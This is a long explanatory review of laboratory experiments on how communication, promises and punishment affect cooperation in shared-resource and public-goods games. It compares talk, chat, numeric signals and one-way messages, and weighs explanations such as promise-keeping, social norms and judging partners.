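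Groups of five students shared an on-screen grid of 29 by 29 cells. Each student moved a figure with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens appeared at a rate that depended on the density of the remaining ones. Each period lasted four minutes and started with 210 tokens, which filled a quarter of the grid. A group that took everything at once would collect only a few more than 210. The best strategy was to wait until the grid was half full, keep it that way for most of the period, and clear it at the end, which would yield about 665 tokens.

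The team ran the experiment with 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played three periods in silence and three in which they could chat by text before the period began, punish one another, or do both. The silent periods came first for about half the groups and last for the others.

Groups that started in silence cleared the grid in about 90 seconds. They were even faster in the second and third periods, so practice alone did not teach them restraint. Janssen and colleagues estimated by regression that a silent group with no earlier chance to talk or punish collected about 290 tokens in its first period and 270 in its third. When groups that had started in silence were allowed to chat, they collected about 407 tokens in the first period and 442 in the third, two thirds of the best possible harvest. They mostly discussed when and where to harvest, and many groups agreed not to harvest for a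 set time so that the tokens could multiply.

The benefit lasted after the chat ended. Groups that chatted before the first three periods and then played in silence did not collect significantly less. By the same regression, they collected about 410 tokens in their first silent period and 391 in their third.

This looks different from the Indiana groups, whose gains shrank within a couple of rounds of a single discussion. Janssen's groups had held three discussions, had seen their plan work, and could watch one another's figures move around the screen. They had also learned the value of waiting, and they still knew it after the chat closed. A sense of obligation might have lasted too, but the harvests would look much the same whether or not it did. Knowledge alone is not a complete explanation, because a player who understands the value of waiting still has reason to grab tokens if the others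 are about to.

In this experiment, a player could punish another at any point in the period by giving up one token to take two from them. The regression shows no significant effect of the option to punish on the harvest, with or without chat. Silent groups that gained the option after three periods collected significantly less than they had before, but harvests in silent groups were already declining.

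In half of the periods when players could punish, nobody did. Without chat, many players feared retaliation, and punished players did retaliate 13 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent with chat. A player who lost two tokens without chat also could not tell whether the complaint was about speed, location or the number of tokens taken. Punished players in groups without chat behaved no differently afterwards from anyone else, while those in groups with chat slowed down. With chat, the main reason players gave for punishing someone was that the person had broken the agreement.

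Groups that could both chat and punish did worse once they lost both powers, but only if they had used punishment. Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishing people eroded the agreement. These groups may also have punished more because they already had cheats among them, in which case the cheating could explain the worse results. Allen Lee, one of the researchers, said in a 2010 university press release, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, that cooperation among students who could talk broke down only when one or two members disregarded the group's rules.

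### Does punishment add anything to talk?

Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested the effects of punishment and communication in a game where, as in the Indiana game, the return on each unit depends on the total. The power to punish did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not the players could also talk and make informal agreements. Talk was significantly more effective than punishment, and Cason and Gangadharan concluded that people who can communicate do not need to punish one another.

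The evidence on punishment by itself is less consistent. An earlier experiment, *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment*, found that it improved cooperation in a common-pool resource game. But the effect was weaker and took longer to appear than in the simpler public-goods games behind much of the enthusiasm for punishment, where every contribution adds the same amount. The ideal in those simpler games is to contribute everything, so anyone who contributes less is visibly falling short. Users of a common-pool resource should ideally take some but not too much, and players who have not talked may disagree about how much that is, which fines alone don't show them.

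Indiana groups earned 85 percent with one discussion and fines, which is still the best evidence for combining the two. Those groups could not talk again after the first meeting, so fines were their only way to respond when someone broke an agreement. Fines may add little where people can meet again. None of these experiments included a player who did not care what the others thought and stood to gain a great deal of money by cheating.

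### Students, stakes and short sessions

Because the payoffs stayed fixed, talk very likely caused most of these improvements. *Taking experiments to the field in indigenous communities* (2013) describes this as strong internal validity, but adds that more research is needed on how far the results hold outside the laboratory.

The sums of money were small. In the 25-token sessions, repeated talk raised a player's average on-screen earnings from 124 to 154 cents a round. Players received half of that in cash, so the agreement was worth about 15 cents a round to each, and even the most profitable breach brought only about 31 cents. In Janssen's game, perfect cooperation would have earned each player $2.66 in four minutes. Many people would keep their word when so little money is at stake. A fisher with a boat loan to repay could face a much harder choice. Casari and Plott more than tripled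 the Indiana payments, and their silent groups still overused the resource, slightly more than theory predicts. That suggests that low pay does not explain why silent groups do badly, but it does not test whether people would keep their promises at higher stakes.

The groups had only five or eight members, and each session ended within two hours. Nobody had to live with a ruined resource afterwards. The Indiana players also knew the exact payoff function, which few real users do. Fishers have to work out how many fish there are and how fast they breed, and may disagree about both. Discussion could help them more, because they have more to learn from one another, or less, because they would first have to agree on what is happening to the fish.

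## Face-to-face talk, text chat and bare numbers compared

The Indiana groups talked in a circle, while Janssen's groups typed messages. Both did much better than silent groups, but they played different games, so we can't tell from their results which medium worked better. Researchers have run many more communication experiments in simpler social dilemmas, and several reviews pool the results.

To combine experiments that measure cooperation on different scales, reviewers convert each result into a standardised effect size, usually written d. This is the difference between average cooperation with and without communication, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If people who talk contribute 8 tokens on average, people who don't talk contribute 5, and the standard deviation is 3, then d is 1. When results follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means the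 average person who talks cooperates more than about 84 percent of those who don't.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effects of communication on cooperation and found an overall d of 1.01. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation is normally distributed, the average player who talked face to face would be more cooperative than 89 percent of players who did not communicate, and the average player who exchanged written messages would be more cooperative than 68 percent of them. Whether players communicated before or during a repeated game made no significant difference.

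An earlier review, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995), covered 35 years of experiments. It compared 130 experimental conditions from 37 studies, according to *Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004). Face-to-face communication had the strongest effect on cooperation of all the features Sally examined, including the number of rounds and the money to be gained by cooperating. Cooperation was higher still when the experimenter suggested that players could make promises.

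Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, used a much larger database, with 2,340 measurements of cooperation from almost 230,000 participants. Communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) increased cooperation most. In experiments that directly compared communication with silence, the average d was 0.46, from 191 effects in 76 studies (*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*). That is less than half Balliet's overall figure and the same as the one for written messages. Punishment had a slightly larger effect, 0.60, but this measures only cooperation, not what players lose by punishing one another.

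The effect also varies widely around the average. Jin and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.69, a moderately harmful effect, and 1.62, a very large benefit. Cooperation was higher with two-way communication than with one-way messages, which did not differ detectably from no communication.

Communication helped most where individual and group interests conflicted most. It also helped more in games where every contribution counts than in games where contributions must reach a threshold. This is surprising because, in theory, people have less reason to believe one another in those cases. Perhaps people already cooperate fairly well when these interests conflict less, so talk can improve cooperation less.

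These averages are an uncertain guide to fisheries and forests. The main analysis by Jin and colleagues covers only prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games in which each contribution adds the same amount, so it excludes the Indiana game. Balliet's written-message studies all date from 2010 or earlier, when typed conversation was less common. The face-to-face studies may also have differed from the written-message studies in other ways, such as the payoffs. Experiments that vary the medium within the same game are better evidence.

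### Chat rooms and face-to-face talk

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, compared three forms of communication in a public-goods game at Brown University. Students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, each student received 10 experimental dollars and decided how many to put into a group account. Each dollar in the account paid 40 cents to every member, so the contributor lost 60 cents while the group as a whole gained 60. If everyone contributed everything, each student earned 16 dollars a round, compared with 10 if nobody contributed.

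In an experiment by Bochet and colleagues, some groups met face to face for five minutes before the first round. Others used an anonymous chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. A third set could exchange only numbers, before every round. The researchers ran each version with and without an option to punish other members, which cost the punisher 25 cents for every dollar taken from the person punished.

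| Communication | Average contribution, out of 10 | Contribution in last round | Average contribution with punishment available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 1.94 | 6.93 |
| Numbers, before every round | 4.68 | 1.95 | 6.72 |
| Chat room, three times | 8.14 | 5.21 | 9.59 |
| Face to face, once | 9.62 | 7.81 | 9.77 |

Chat worked almost as well as meeting in person, even though players could not see or hear who was writing. The difference was statistically weak and came partly from one chat group that did badly. However, the chat groups had three conversations and the groups that met in person had only one, so a single chat might have worked less well.

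The chat groups seem to have had more trouble keeping an agreement than reaching one. They contributed 9.25 dollars on average in the rounds right after a chat, but only 7.34 in rounds 3 and 6, just before the next one. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players cheated when they knew they could soon repair the damage. One player went from contributing 10 dollars to nothing just before a chat, then begged the others to believe it was a typing error. Contributions often recovered after the chat. When players could punish one another, the declines before each chat largely disappeared, and chat groups contributed as much as face-to-face groups.

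Punishment did not raise earnings in any medium, because its costs cancelled out the gains. Groups that could talk or chat earned about 15 to 16 dollars a round whether or not they could punish, while silent groups that could punish earned 12.5 dollars.

A later experiment at the University of Hawaii found no clear difference between typing and talking. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015), in *Facebook-to-Facebook*, suspected that young adults were so used to communicating online that meeting in person no longer gave them an advantage. They recruited 124 students with Facebook accounts for a similar public-goods game. Everyone played ten silent rounds, then joined a new group of four. Most of these groups had a ten-minute conversation before playing ten more rounds.

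| Communication between the two halves | Groups | Average contribution before, out of 10 | Average contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Face to face | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 |
| Facebook group, with names and photographs | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 |
| Anonymous text chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 |

The three media did not differ significantly. Of the 25 groups that communicated, 23 sustained full contributions until the second-to-last round, with only occasional lapses. One of the two exceptions was a Facebook group that never discussed the game. Names and photographs made no detectable difference either, since groups using anonymous chat did as well as those using Facebook.

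With so few groups, and most players contributing the maximum, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for face-to-face talk. The task was also easy to discuss, because the best plan was for everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, but harvesters have to find a total between too little and too much, then decide how to share it.

Abatayo and colleagues also ran a trust game, in which one player could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient chose how much to return. Communication led players to send more, by similar amounts in all three media, even though face-to-face groups exchanged 121 messages on average, compared with 76 by chat and 35 on Facebook. The Facebook groups, however, spent a larger share of their messages on the game.

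### E-mail, video and voice

E-mail has been less effective than chat at raising contributions. Bochet and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which groups of five either met in person or exchanged e-mails before a public-goods game. The e-mail groups contributed 24 percent less than those who met, but much more than groups that could not communicate. In a chat room, everybody sees the same messages in the same order, whereas e-mail users had to open messages one at a time and could each read them in a different order.

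Walther (2025), in *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior*, adds that Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no difference between the media in a version of the game where personal and group interests did not conflict. Meeting in person helped only when players could gain by letting the others down, so the e-mail users seem to have understood the game as well as those who met in person.

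An experiment by Elena Rocco and Massimo Warglien (1996) is especially relevant to shared resources because it used the Indiana harvesting game. Abatayo and colleagues report that electronic messages were far less effective than face-to-face talk. Most participants spent their time writing messages instead of reading and answering those of others. Bochet and colleagues note that players in a related e-mail experiment by Rocco had a harder task than players in their own study, because the groups had to find an intermediate level of investment. A disorderly conversation probably does more harm when a group has to work out a quota than when everyone can agree to contribute everything.

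Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels (2003), in *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation*, tested which parts of a face-to-face meeting matter. They ran seven versions of a public-goods game that differed only in how players communicated beforehand. Players who held a video conference from separate rooms did as well as players who met around a table, and both groups contributed the maximum until the final rounds. Players who could hear but not see one another contributed only slightly more than silent players. Seeing the others on a screen without being able to talk didn't help.

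The conversations had very similar content across the media, so the audio groups did not fail because they had less to discuss. Brosig and colleagues concluded that groups succeeded when they could coordinate during the discussion, and that the medium affected how high and how stable cooperation was. Other versions allowed only one-way communication, which leaves little room for coordination.

Anonymous chat should not work so well if people need to see one another's faces, but the seating may explain part of this conflict. Brosig and colleagues kept players apart in every condition except the face-to-face one. At Brown, all the players sat in the same computer room, so those using the chat could see that their partners were real students, though they did not know which ones. Sally's review also found less cooperation when experimenters isolated players from one another. Nobody seems to have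 tested this explanation by running the same chat with players in one room and in separate buildings.

Walther reviewed 21 studies of communication media and found that, in public-goods games and prisoner's dilemmas, face-to-face groups cooperated at least as much as groups that used text. Video reduced the gap. The studies did not establish why meeting in person helps.

### Bare numbers

The groups at Brown that could exchange only numbers had the most opportunities to communicate and gained nothing on average. Before each round, every member typed a "possible" contribution, saw what the others had typed, and could revise their own for up to 90 seconds. These numbers then disappeared, and everyone made their real decision.

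Other experiments had similar results. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reports that Chen and Komorita (1994) found no benefit from stating intended contributions. Wilson and Sell (1997) found that players who had to announce their intentions contributed less than players who could not communicate.

Bochet and Putterman examined the individual decisions at Brown and found that players responded to the numbers, which argues against the simplest explanation, that players ignored them as in a babbling equilibrium. Players who announced more usually contributed more, and players adjusted their announcements towards those of others. When punishment was available, players who contributed less than they had announced were punished by about an extra 19 cents for every dollar of the shortfall.

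The average combined two opposite effects. Among the most cooperative groups, those that used numbers did better than the silent ones, but among the least cooperative groups, they did worse. Some players announced large contributions to encourage the others, then kept the money. For every dollar by which a group's announcements exceeded its contributions in the first four rounds, members contributed about 95 cents less on average in rounds 5 to 9. The false announcements may have reduced trust, or groups with more dishonest players may have had more selfish players throughout.

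Bochet and Putterman then tested whether numbers would work better with a promise attached. After exchanging numbers, players could choose the sentence "I promise to contribute __ to the group account this period" or make no promise. Some participants chuckled or raised their eyebrows when the instructions mentioned that the computer would not stop anyone from contributing a different amount.

The promise made no significant difference on its own. When players could also punish one another, it raised contributions and earnings above those in every other version Bochet and Putterman compared, though none of those versions included free conversation. Players who broke a promise lost about 4 dollars to punishment. A player who promises 10 dollars and contributes nothing gains 6 dollars before any punishment, so punishment could cancel most of that gain.

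### What words add

Players who can only announce numbers can't explain what they mean by them. If a player in the Indiana game announces "4", the others can't tell whether this is a prediction, an offer that depends on what they do, a proposal that everybody should invest 4, or a trick to make them hold back. If one player announces 4 and another 8, neither can explain why a total of 36 would earn the group the most, or ask what the other is thinking.

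Players using free text can do all of this and also object to a plan, ask everyone to confirm it, or apologise for breaking it. Bochet and colleagues looked at what the chat groups at Brown wrote. About a third of the messages had nothing to do with the experiment. Of the rest, roughly a quarter discussed the best strategy, for example by pointing out what everyone would earn by contributing 10. Most of the remaining messages committed the writer to the plan or encouraged the team. Few players suggested using punishment to enforce an agreement, even when punishment was available.

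The ready-made promise may have had so little effect without punishment because players made it without the discussion that normally leads up to a commitment. But the experiment is not a fair test of promises in general, because the instructions drew attention to how easily players could break them. People may also feel more bound by a promise they volunteer in their own words than by one they select from a menu.

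Bare numbers could be more useful in a harvesting game than in a public-goods game, since players need to agree on a quantity that is not obvious. They could also be more confusing, because a low number might reflect either restraint or a misunderstanding of the game. All three experiments with bare numbers used public-goods games, so they did not test either possibility.

### When talking takes time away from harvesting

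Most laboratory groups hold their discussions before they start harvesting, so talking takes no time away from the harvest. In the Indiana experiments where players had to pay for a meeting, discussion still helped, but less than when it was free. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, made some groups give up harvesting time to communicate. In the harvesting game in which five students collect regrowing tokens on a shared grid, these groups could type messages only during the four-minute harvest, and players had to stop collecting tokens to write.

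In the experiment, 44 groups each played three periods with chat and three without, in either order. For comparison, some groups had a separate four-minute chat before each harvest. In about half the groups, players could see only the part of the grid near their own figure, but this made less difference than restricting chat.

Players wrote far less when they had to interrupt their harvest to chat. Groups that chatted in the last three periods sent about 54 messages per period when they had separate time for it and about 11 when they did not. Even this restricted chat helped, as all 12 groups that began without communication and then gained it increased their harvests, by 4 to 61 percent.

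Harvests rose less with restricted chat than with separate chat time. Among groups that could see the whole grid, the average rose from about 345 to 433 tokens with restricted chat and from 271 to 480 with separate chat time. Comparing percentage gains exaggerates the difference, because the restricted-chat groups already harvested more without chat. Janssen, Tyson and Lee ran the restricted-chat groups two years after the others, so the two sets of students may not have been fully comparable.

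A few messages could be enough to improve a group's results. The group with the largest improvement went from 325 to 524 tokens per period and sent 14 messages in three periods. Four seconds into its first period with chat, one player typed "WAIT!!!!!!!" Others asked everyone to share and explained that the tokens would grow back. In the next period, somebody proposed taking all the tokens in the last 30 seconds. Among groups that started in silence, the two that harvested least with restricted chat sent 52 and 55 messages. Groups that exhausted their tokens early had more time to type, so a large number of messages could be a result of failure.

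Groups that started with chat harvested significantly less after losing it, whereas in the earlier experiment with the same game, harvests did not fall significantly after the chat ended. Nine of the ten groups that started with restricted chat did worse without it. They still knew that tokens grow back, so knowing this alone was not enough to maintain their harvests.

Janssen, Tyson and Lee suggest that a message may be more convincing when the writer gives up harvesting time to send it. In the model by Kirchsteiger and colleagues, a signal can identify cooperative players only if a selfish player would end up worse off by sending it falsely. That condition probably did not hold here, because players who typed while tokens remained did not earn significantly less than those who stayed silent. A selfish player could therefore have typed "share", lost little by doing so, and gained if the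 others held back.

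## Why talk works for people

A harvester who types "share" gives the others no material reason to harvest less, but they often do. Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations, and several may apply to the same conversation. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What talk changes | Prediction that sets it apart |
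|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | Players see which choices pay the group best | A clear explanation from the experimenter should work as well as a discussion |
| Promises | Players feel bound by what they said | Players should keep their word even when this no longer helps their group |
| Group identity | Players care more about their group | Any friendly conversation should help, but only towards members of the group |
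| Social norms | Players think of a shared rule and expect others to follow it | Anything that brings the rule to mind should help, even without promises |
| Reading character | Players can tell who is trustworthy | Players should guess better who will cooperate |
| Less social distance | Strangers become real people | Seeing the others should help, even in silence |
| A shared plan | People who cooperate if others do learn what to do together | One person's proposal should help, even if the others promise nothing |

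Most of the tests below involve a single, private choice, so players have no later rounds to protect.

### Understanding the game

The Indiana players found it hard to work out the best strategy, so they had a lot to learn from one another. *The possibility of co-operation*, a review from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adds that many fell back on rules from childhood, such as taking turns or sharing equally.

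In simpler games, however, talk helps even people who already understand the payoffs. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) describes ten years of experiments with more than 1,000 students and townspeople in Oregon, Utah and Arizona. Each player received a few dollars and chose once, in private, whether to keep the money or give it to the group. The experimenters first quizzed the players on the payoffs and explained them again to anyone who made a mistake.

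In one version, nine players had $5 each, and all nine received a $10 bonus if at least five gave up their money. In silent groups 47 percent gave, compared with 84 percent in groups that had talked. The groups that talked learned how many gifts were needed only after their discussion, so they could not simply appoint five givers. The team also tried a simpler game with five players, in which nobody received the bonus unless all five gave. Everyone could see that the best plan was for everyone to give, but without discussion the players could not count on one another to do it. Only 64 percent gave, and none of the five groups earned the bonus.

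Discussion might also persuade players that giving is in their own interest, because a single gift can decide whether the group gets its bonus. To test this, the team changed the rules so that a player's gift could never help that player earn a bonus. Without discussion, 28 percent of the players who could give did so, compared with 24 out of 25 after a discussion.

More recently, Hoenow and Pourviseh found a similar result outside the laboratory, in a public-goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Discussing the game improved the villagers' understanding of it, but the better understanding did not explain their higher contributions.

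### Promises and group identity

Robyn Dawes and two colleagues compared four communication conditions in 1977. According to *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013), 27 percent of players cooperated without talking and 35 percent after discussing something unrelated. Cooperation rose to 74 percent when they could discuss the dilemma, and to 84 percent when they also stated their intentions, though the last two figures did not differ significantly.

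Dawes and colleagues thought that discussing the dilemma had made players feel they belonged to a group. Meleady and colleagues are not convinced, because in other experiments people favoured their own group even when they had never met its members and the experimenter had assigned them to it on a trivial basis, such as how many dots they saw on a screen. If group identity is so easy to create, it is not clear why a conversation about an unrelated topic should fail to create it.

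John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Dawes set out to separate the explanations in 1988. They divided 14 people at random between two rooms and gave each person $6. Anyone who gave up the $6 provided $2 for each of six other people, so if everyone gave, everyone ended up with $12. Some groups expected their gifts to go to people in their own room, and others to people in the other room. Half the groups talked for up to ten minutes. The experimenters then told half the groups that their gifts would go to the opposite room from the one they had expected.

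| Who would benefit, as first announced | Who would benefit in the end | Gave without discussion | Gave after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 38% | 79% |
| Own group | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| Other group | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| Other group | Other group | 20% | 29% |

Discussion increased giving by 41 percentage points when the money stayed in the room, but by only 9 when players expected throughout that it would go to the other room. Caporael, Dawes, Orbell and van de Kragt see this difference as evidence that talk works through group identity. If talk only awakened people's consciences, it should have increased giving by similar amounts in both cases.

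The results from groups that learned of a switch seem better explained by promises than by group identity. Players who had talked about helping their own group, then learned that the money would go to strangers, still gave 59 percent of the time, about twice as often as players who had not talked. Meleady and colleagues attribute this to commitment. In the opposite switch, players talked for up to ten minutes expecting the money to go to strangers, then learned that their own group would benefit. They gave no more often than players who had not talked, which is harder to explain by group identity. They probably had little reason to promise one another anything.

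Promises do not explain everything in the table either. The drop from 79 to 59 percent suggests that some players cared who received the money, or felt that the switch released them from the agreement. After the switch, their own earnings also depended on people in the other room, with whom they had made no agreement.

The same researchers also looked at who had made promises. FAO reports that groups in which everyone promised to give cooperated substantially more than other groups. In the other groups, players who had promised were no more likely to give than those who had not, and the number of others who promised made no difference to whether a player gave. These results do not fit a model in which breaking a promise carries a fixed penalty. Players may have understood their promises as conditional, so that one person's refusal to promise released the rest.

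Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, tested the role of promises by varying how much one person's contribution was likely to help the group. Players who cared mainly about the group should have given less when their contribution would hardly help, while those who cared about keeping a promise should have given anyway. Discussion increased cooperation by a similar amount whether a contribution made a large or small difference. Even when the difference was small, cooperation was 30 percent higher with discussion than without it. Players who identified more with their group cooperated somewhat more, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect of discussion. The adjustment may have missed some of the influence of group identity, because a questionnaire measures it imperfectly.

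Kelly Bouas and Samuel Komorita reached a similar result in 1996. Henry (2000) explains in *Perceptions of Cooperation in a Longitudinal Social Dilemma* that groups felt equally united whether they had discussed the dilemma or something else, but only those that had discussed the dilemma cooperated more. The best predictor of a player's choice was whether they expected the others to cooperate. The stakes were low, since the players were competing for lottery tickets.

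Henry then followed 119 students who spent seven weeks in groups of three or four, writing essays together that counted towards their grades. Students could leave the work to the others and still share the grade. Over time, they rated one another's contributions more highly, but their sense of group identity did not grow. These ratings are less reliable than a record of who did the work, because people may rate one another more generously as they get used to working together.

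The experiment in Namibia suggests a larger role for group identity, or at least familiarity. Some villagers talked about an unrelated topic before they knew they would play a game. They contributed more than villagers who had not talked, though less than those who discussed the game itself. Both kinds of conversation helped mainly when group members were not already close. In most earlier experiments, players already knew about the dilemma and the experimenters told them not to mention it, which may have made their conversations unnatural.

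### Why people keep promises

Most players who kept their word in a 1997 experiment seem to have done so for their own reasons, not because they feared that others would find out if they broke it. Norbert Kerr and colleagues videotaped group discussions while the experimenters were out of the room. They told some groups that everyone would learn what each member had chosen. In other groups, an experimenter came back with a ruined cassette, said that the recorder had broken, and assured the players that nobody would ever identify their choices. Meleady and colleagues report that cooperation was equally high in both cases.

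One possible reason is guilt. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in *Promises and Partnership* (2006) that people dislike falling short of what they think others expect of them, which economists call guilt aversion. On this account, a promise works by raising the listener's expectations, which the speaker would then feel guilty about disappointing. The promise has no special force of its own. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, players who thought their partners expected more of them behaved more generously.

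But the same pattern would appear if people simply disliked breaking their word, because someone who intends to keep a promise will probably assume that the listener expects them to. Christoph Vanberg separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008).

Suppose Anna promises to share some money with Ben, and Carl makes the same promise to Dana. The experimenter then switches partners, so Anna decides how much Dana gets. Anna knows about the switch and can read what Carl told Dana. Dana does not know and still expects a share. If Anna wants to avoid disappointing people, she should treat Dana as well as she would have treated Ben, because both expect the same. If she mainly wants to keep her own word, she should be less generous to Dana, to whom she has promised nothing.

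Vanberg found that players were more generous to people they had made a promise to than to people who had received a promise from someone else. The players thought both groups expected about the same, so expectations alone could not explain the difference. Expectations may still matter once a person has made a promise. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how strongly listeners could expect a promise to be kept, and found that speakers were more likely to keep it when those expectations were higher.

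Trustworthy people may also make more promises without the promises changing what they do. In a trust game, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2014) prevented some messages from reaching the other player. The senders knew this but still tended to keep their promises, which is hard to explain as guilt about disappointing the listener. However, players who could only send messages unrelated to the game were about as trustworthy, which suggests that making a promise had not changed anyone's behaviour.

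Letting people make commitments does not always help either. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Cooperation fell when they could publicly commit to an action.

### Social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *Covenants without Swords* (2002) that discussion works by eliciting social norms rather than by strengthening group identity. In her account, people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others think they should follow it too. A discussion can produce both beliefs. If seven people say that they will invest 4 tokens and that everyone ought to, the eighth learns what they plan to do and what they consider right.

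This would explain why promises mattered only in groups where everyone made one, since a single refusal suggests that not everyone supports the norm. It also fits Ostrom's view that the Indiana players arrived with a norm of keeping promises.

The norm account overlaps so much with the promise account that few experiments separate them. *Encouraging cooperation* comes closest. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, participants worked together on an unrelated coordination task that had real consequences for them. They could not make promises about the dilemma, but they cooperated more in it, apparently because the task had made them think of cooperative norms. Dividing people into arbitrary groups had only a weak effect.

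The Namibian results fit Bicchieri's account less well. Villagers who discussed the game contributed more than those who did not, but both groups expected almost the same contributions from others. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that the villagers who talked were following personal standards, or their beliefs about what others approved of, rather than predictions of what others would do.

### Reading a partner

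People may also use a conversation to judge whether they can trust someone. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to measure how much this contributes. They analysed data from 276 people in Amsterdam who played a prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. Each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator nothing.

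All the pairs met, but those in the baseline condition met only after choosing, so any concern about facing the other person was present in every condition. In one of the conversation conditions, players could say only things that would be true whichever choice they made. This ruled out promises but let them discuss the game or get to know each other.

Players also estimated the chance that their partner had cooperated. The last column of the table gives the difference between their average estimates for partners who cooperated and partners who defected. It would be 0 if players were guessing blindly and 100 if they were always right.

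| Before choosing | Cooperated | Accuracy of estimates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 21% | 6 |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% | 2 |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% | 16 |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% | 37 |

In an experiment by Simin He and colleagues, seeing the other person in silence for ten seconds made no significant difference. A 1999 experiment by Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey had found that seeing the other person helped, but their participants were classmates, and those in the anonymous condition never met their partners. Simin He's team thinks the classmates who saw each other were protecting their reputations. Ten seconds may also be too short to make a stranger feel less distant.

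Unrestricted talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points compared with the baseline. He and colleagues divided this increase into two parts. They first used the three conditions without promises to measure how often players cooperated at each level of confidence in their partner. Players almost never cooperated when they expected defection and almost always did when they were confident of cooperation. From these rates, He and colleagues estimated that the players who had talked freely would have cooperated 62.4 percent of the time without promises, given their confidence in their partners. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. He and colleagues attributed this difference, about 26 percent of the total effect, to players' commitment to their own promises, and the remaining 74 percent to "type recognition", meaning that players could tell who was cooperative.

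The 74 percent includes everything that made players more confident in their partners, whether they had judged their partner's character or agreed on a plan, as well as the effect of promises on the people who heard them. Allowing promises raised cooperation from 43 to 77 percent, which is 34 of the 56 points. By this calculation, about 15 of those 34 points came from speakers feeling bound and the other 19 from listeners feeling reassured.

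Some evidence suggests that players could judge their partners. Of the 61 players who made a promise, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who did not, so a refusal to promise was a useful warning. But talk seems to have done more than expose selfish people. Players classified as selfish by a separate test of generosity cooperated much less than others in the baseline condition, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the other conditions.

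The calculation also assumes that confidence leads to cooperation. Some players may instead have decided to defect and then justified this to themselves by expecting the worst of their partner. He and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though it would not explain why the estimates became more accurate after a conversation.

### From pairs to groups

Judging whom to trust is harder in larger groups, because a player in a pair has one person to judge and a player in the Indiana game has seven. If each of those seven independently had a 77 percent chance of keeping an agreement, all seven would keep it only 16 percent of the time. In practice, the chances are not independent, because people who have talked tend to make the same choice. But even a good judge of character will often be in a group with at least one person who cheats.

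Harvesters also have more options than players in a prisoner's dilemma, who must either cooperate or defect. A harvester who doubts one member of the group can take slightly more than agreed without abandoning the agreement. In the Indiana game, players saw only the group's total and could not test their judgement of any one person.

Groups have other ways to gain confidence. If everyone at a meeting promises to keep to a quota, each member can hear that nobody has objected, without judging the character of the other seven. Groups using anonymous chat at Brown University and in Hawaii also cooperated at high rates, so people do not need to see one another's faces. The 74 percent is therefore best treated as a result about pairs, and we cannot use it to estimate how much of the improvement in a fishery would come from recognising trustworthy people.

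### A plan without mutual promises

When only one member of a group can speak, the members cannot exchange promises. An earlier experiment by Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels let players listen to people outside their group. Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, wanted the message to come from someone with a stake in the result, so they randomly chose one member of each group to write to the other three.

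In the experiment described in *Leading by words*, students in Jena, Germany, played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each player received 25 units per round, and every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each member. The later version of the paper reports that silent groups contributed 57 percent of their money in the first of ten rounds and 19 percent in the last. Groups in which one member could write to the others started at about 90 percent and were still contributing more than 80 percent in the ninth round. Whether the writer sent one message at the start or could send one before every round made no significant difference. In a game with only one round, a message raised the average contribution from 6.9 to 14.6 units.

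Most writers proposed a specific contribution, usually the full amount, and stressed that everyone had to do the same. Many also calculated what each person would earn. Writers rarely promised anything themselves, and in the ten-round games only two of the 36 did so in their first message. Still, writing "let's all put in 25" implies that the writer will too, so the experiment rules out mutual promises but not an implied promise by the writer.

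Clear proposals probably work because conditional cooperators then know what to expect from the others. Jin and colleagues found no detectable benefit from one-way messages in their much larger review, so the freedom to explain a plan may matter. In *Leading by Words in Privileged Groups*, proposals worked just as well when the writer stood to gain most from everyone else's contributions, even though game theory predicts that listeners have good reason to distrust such a writer.

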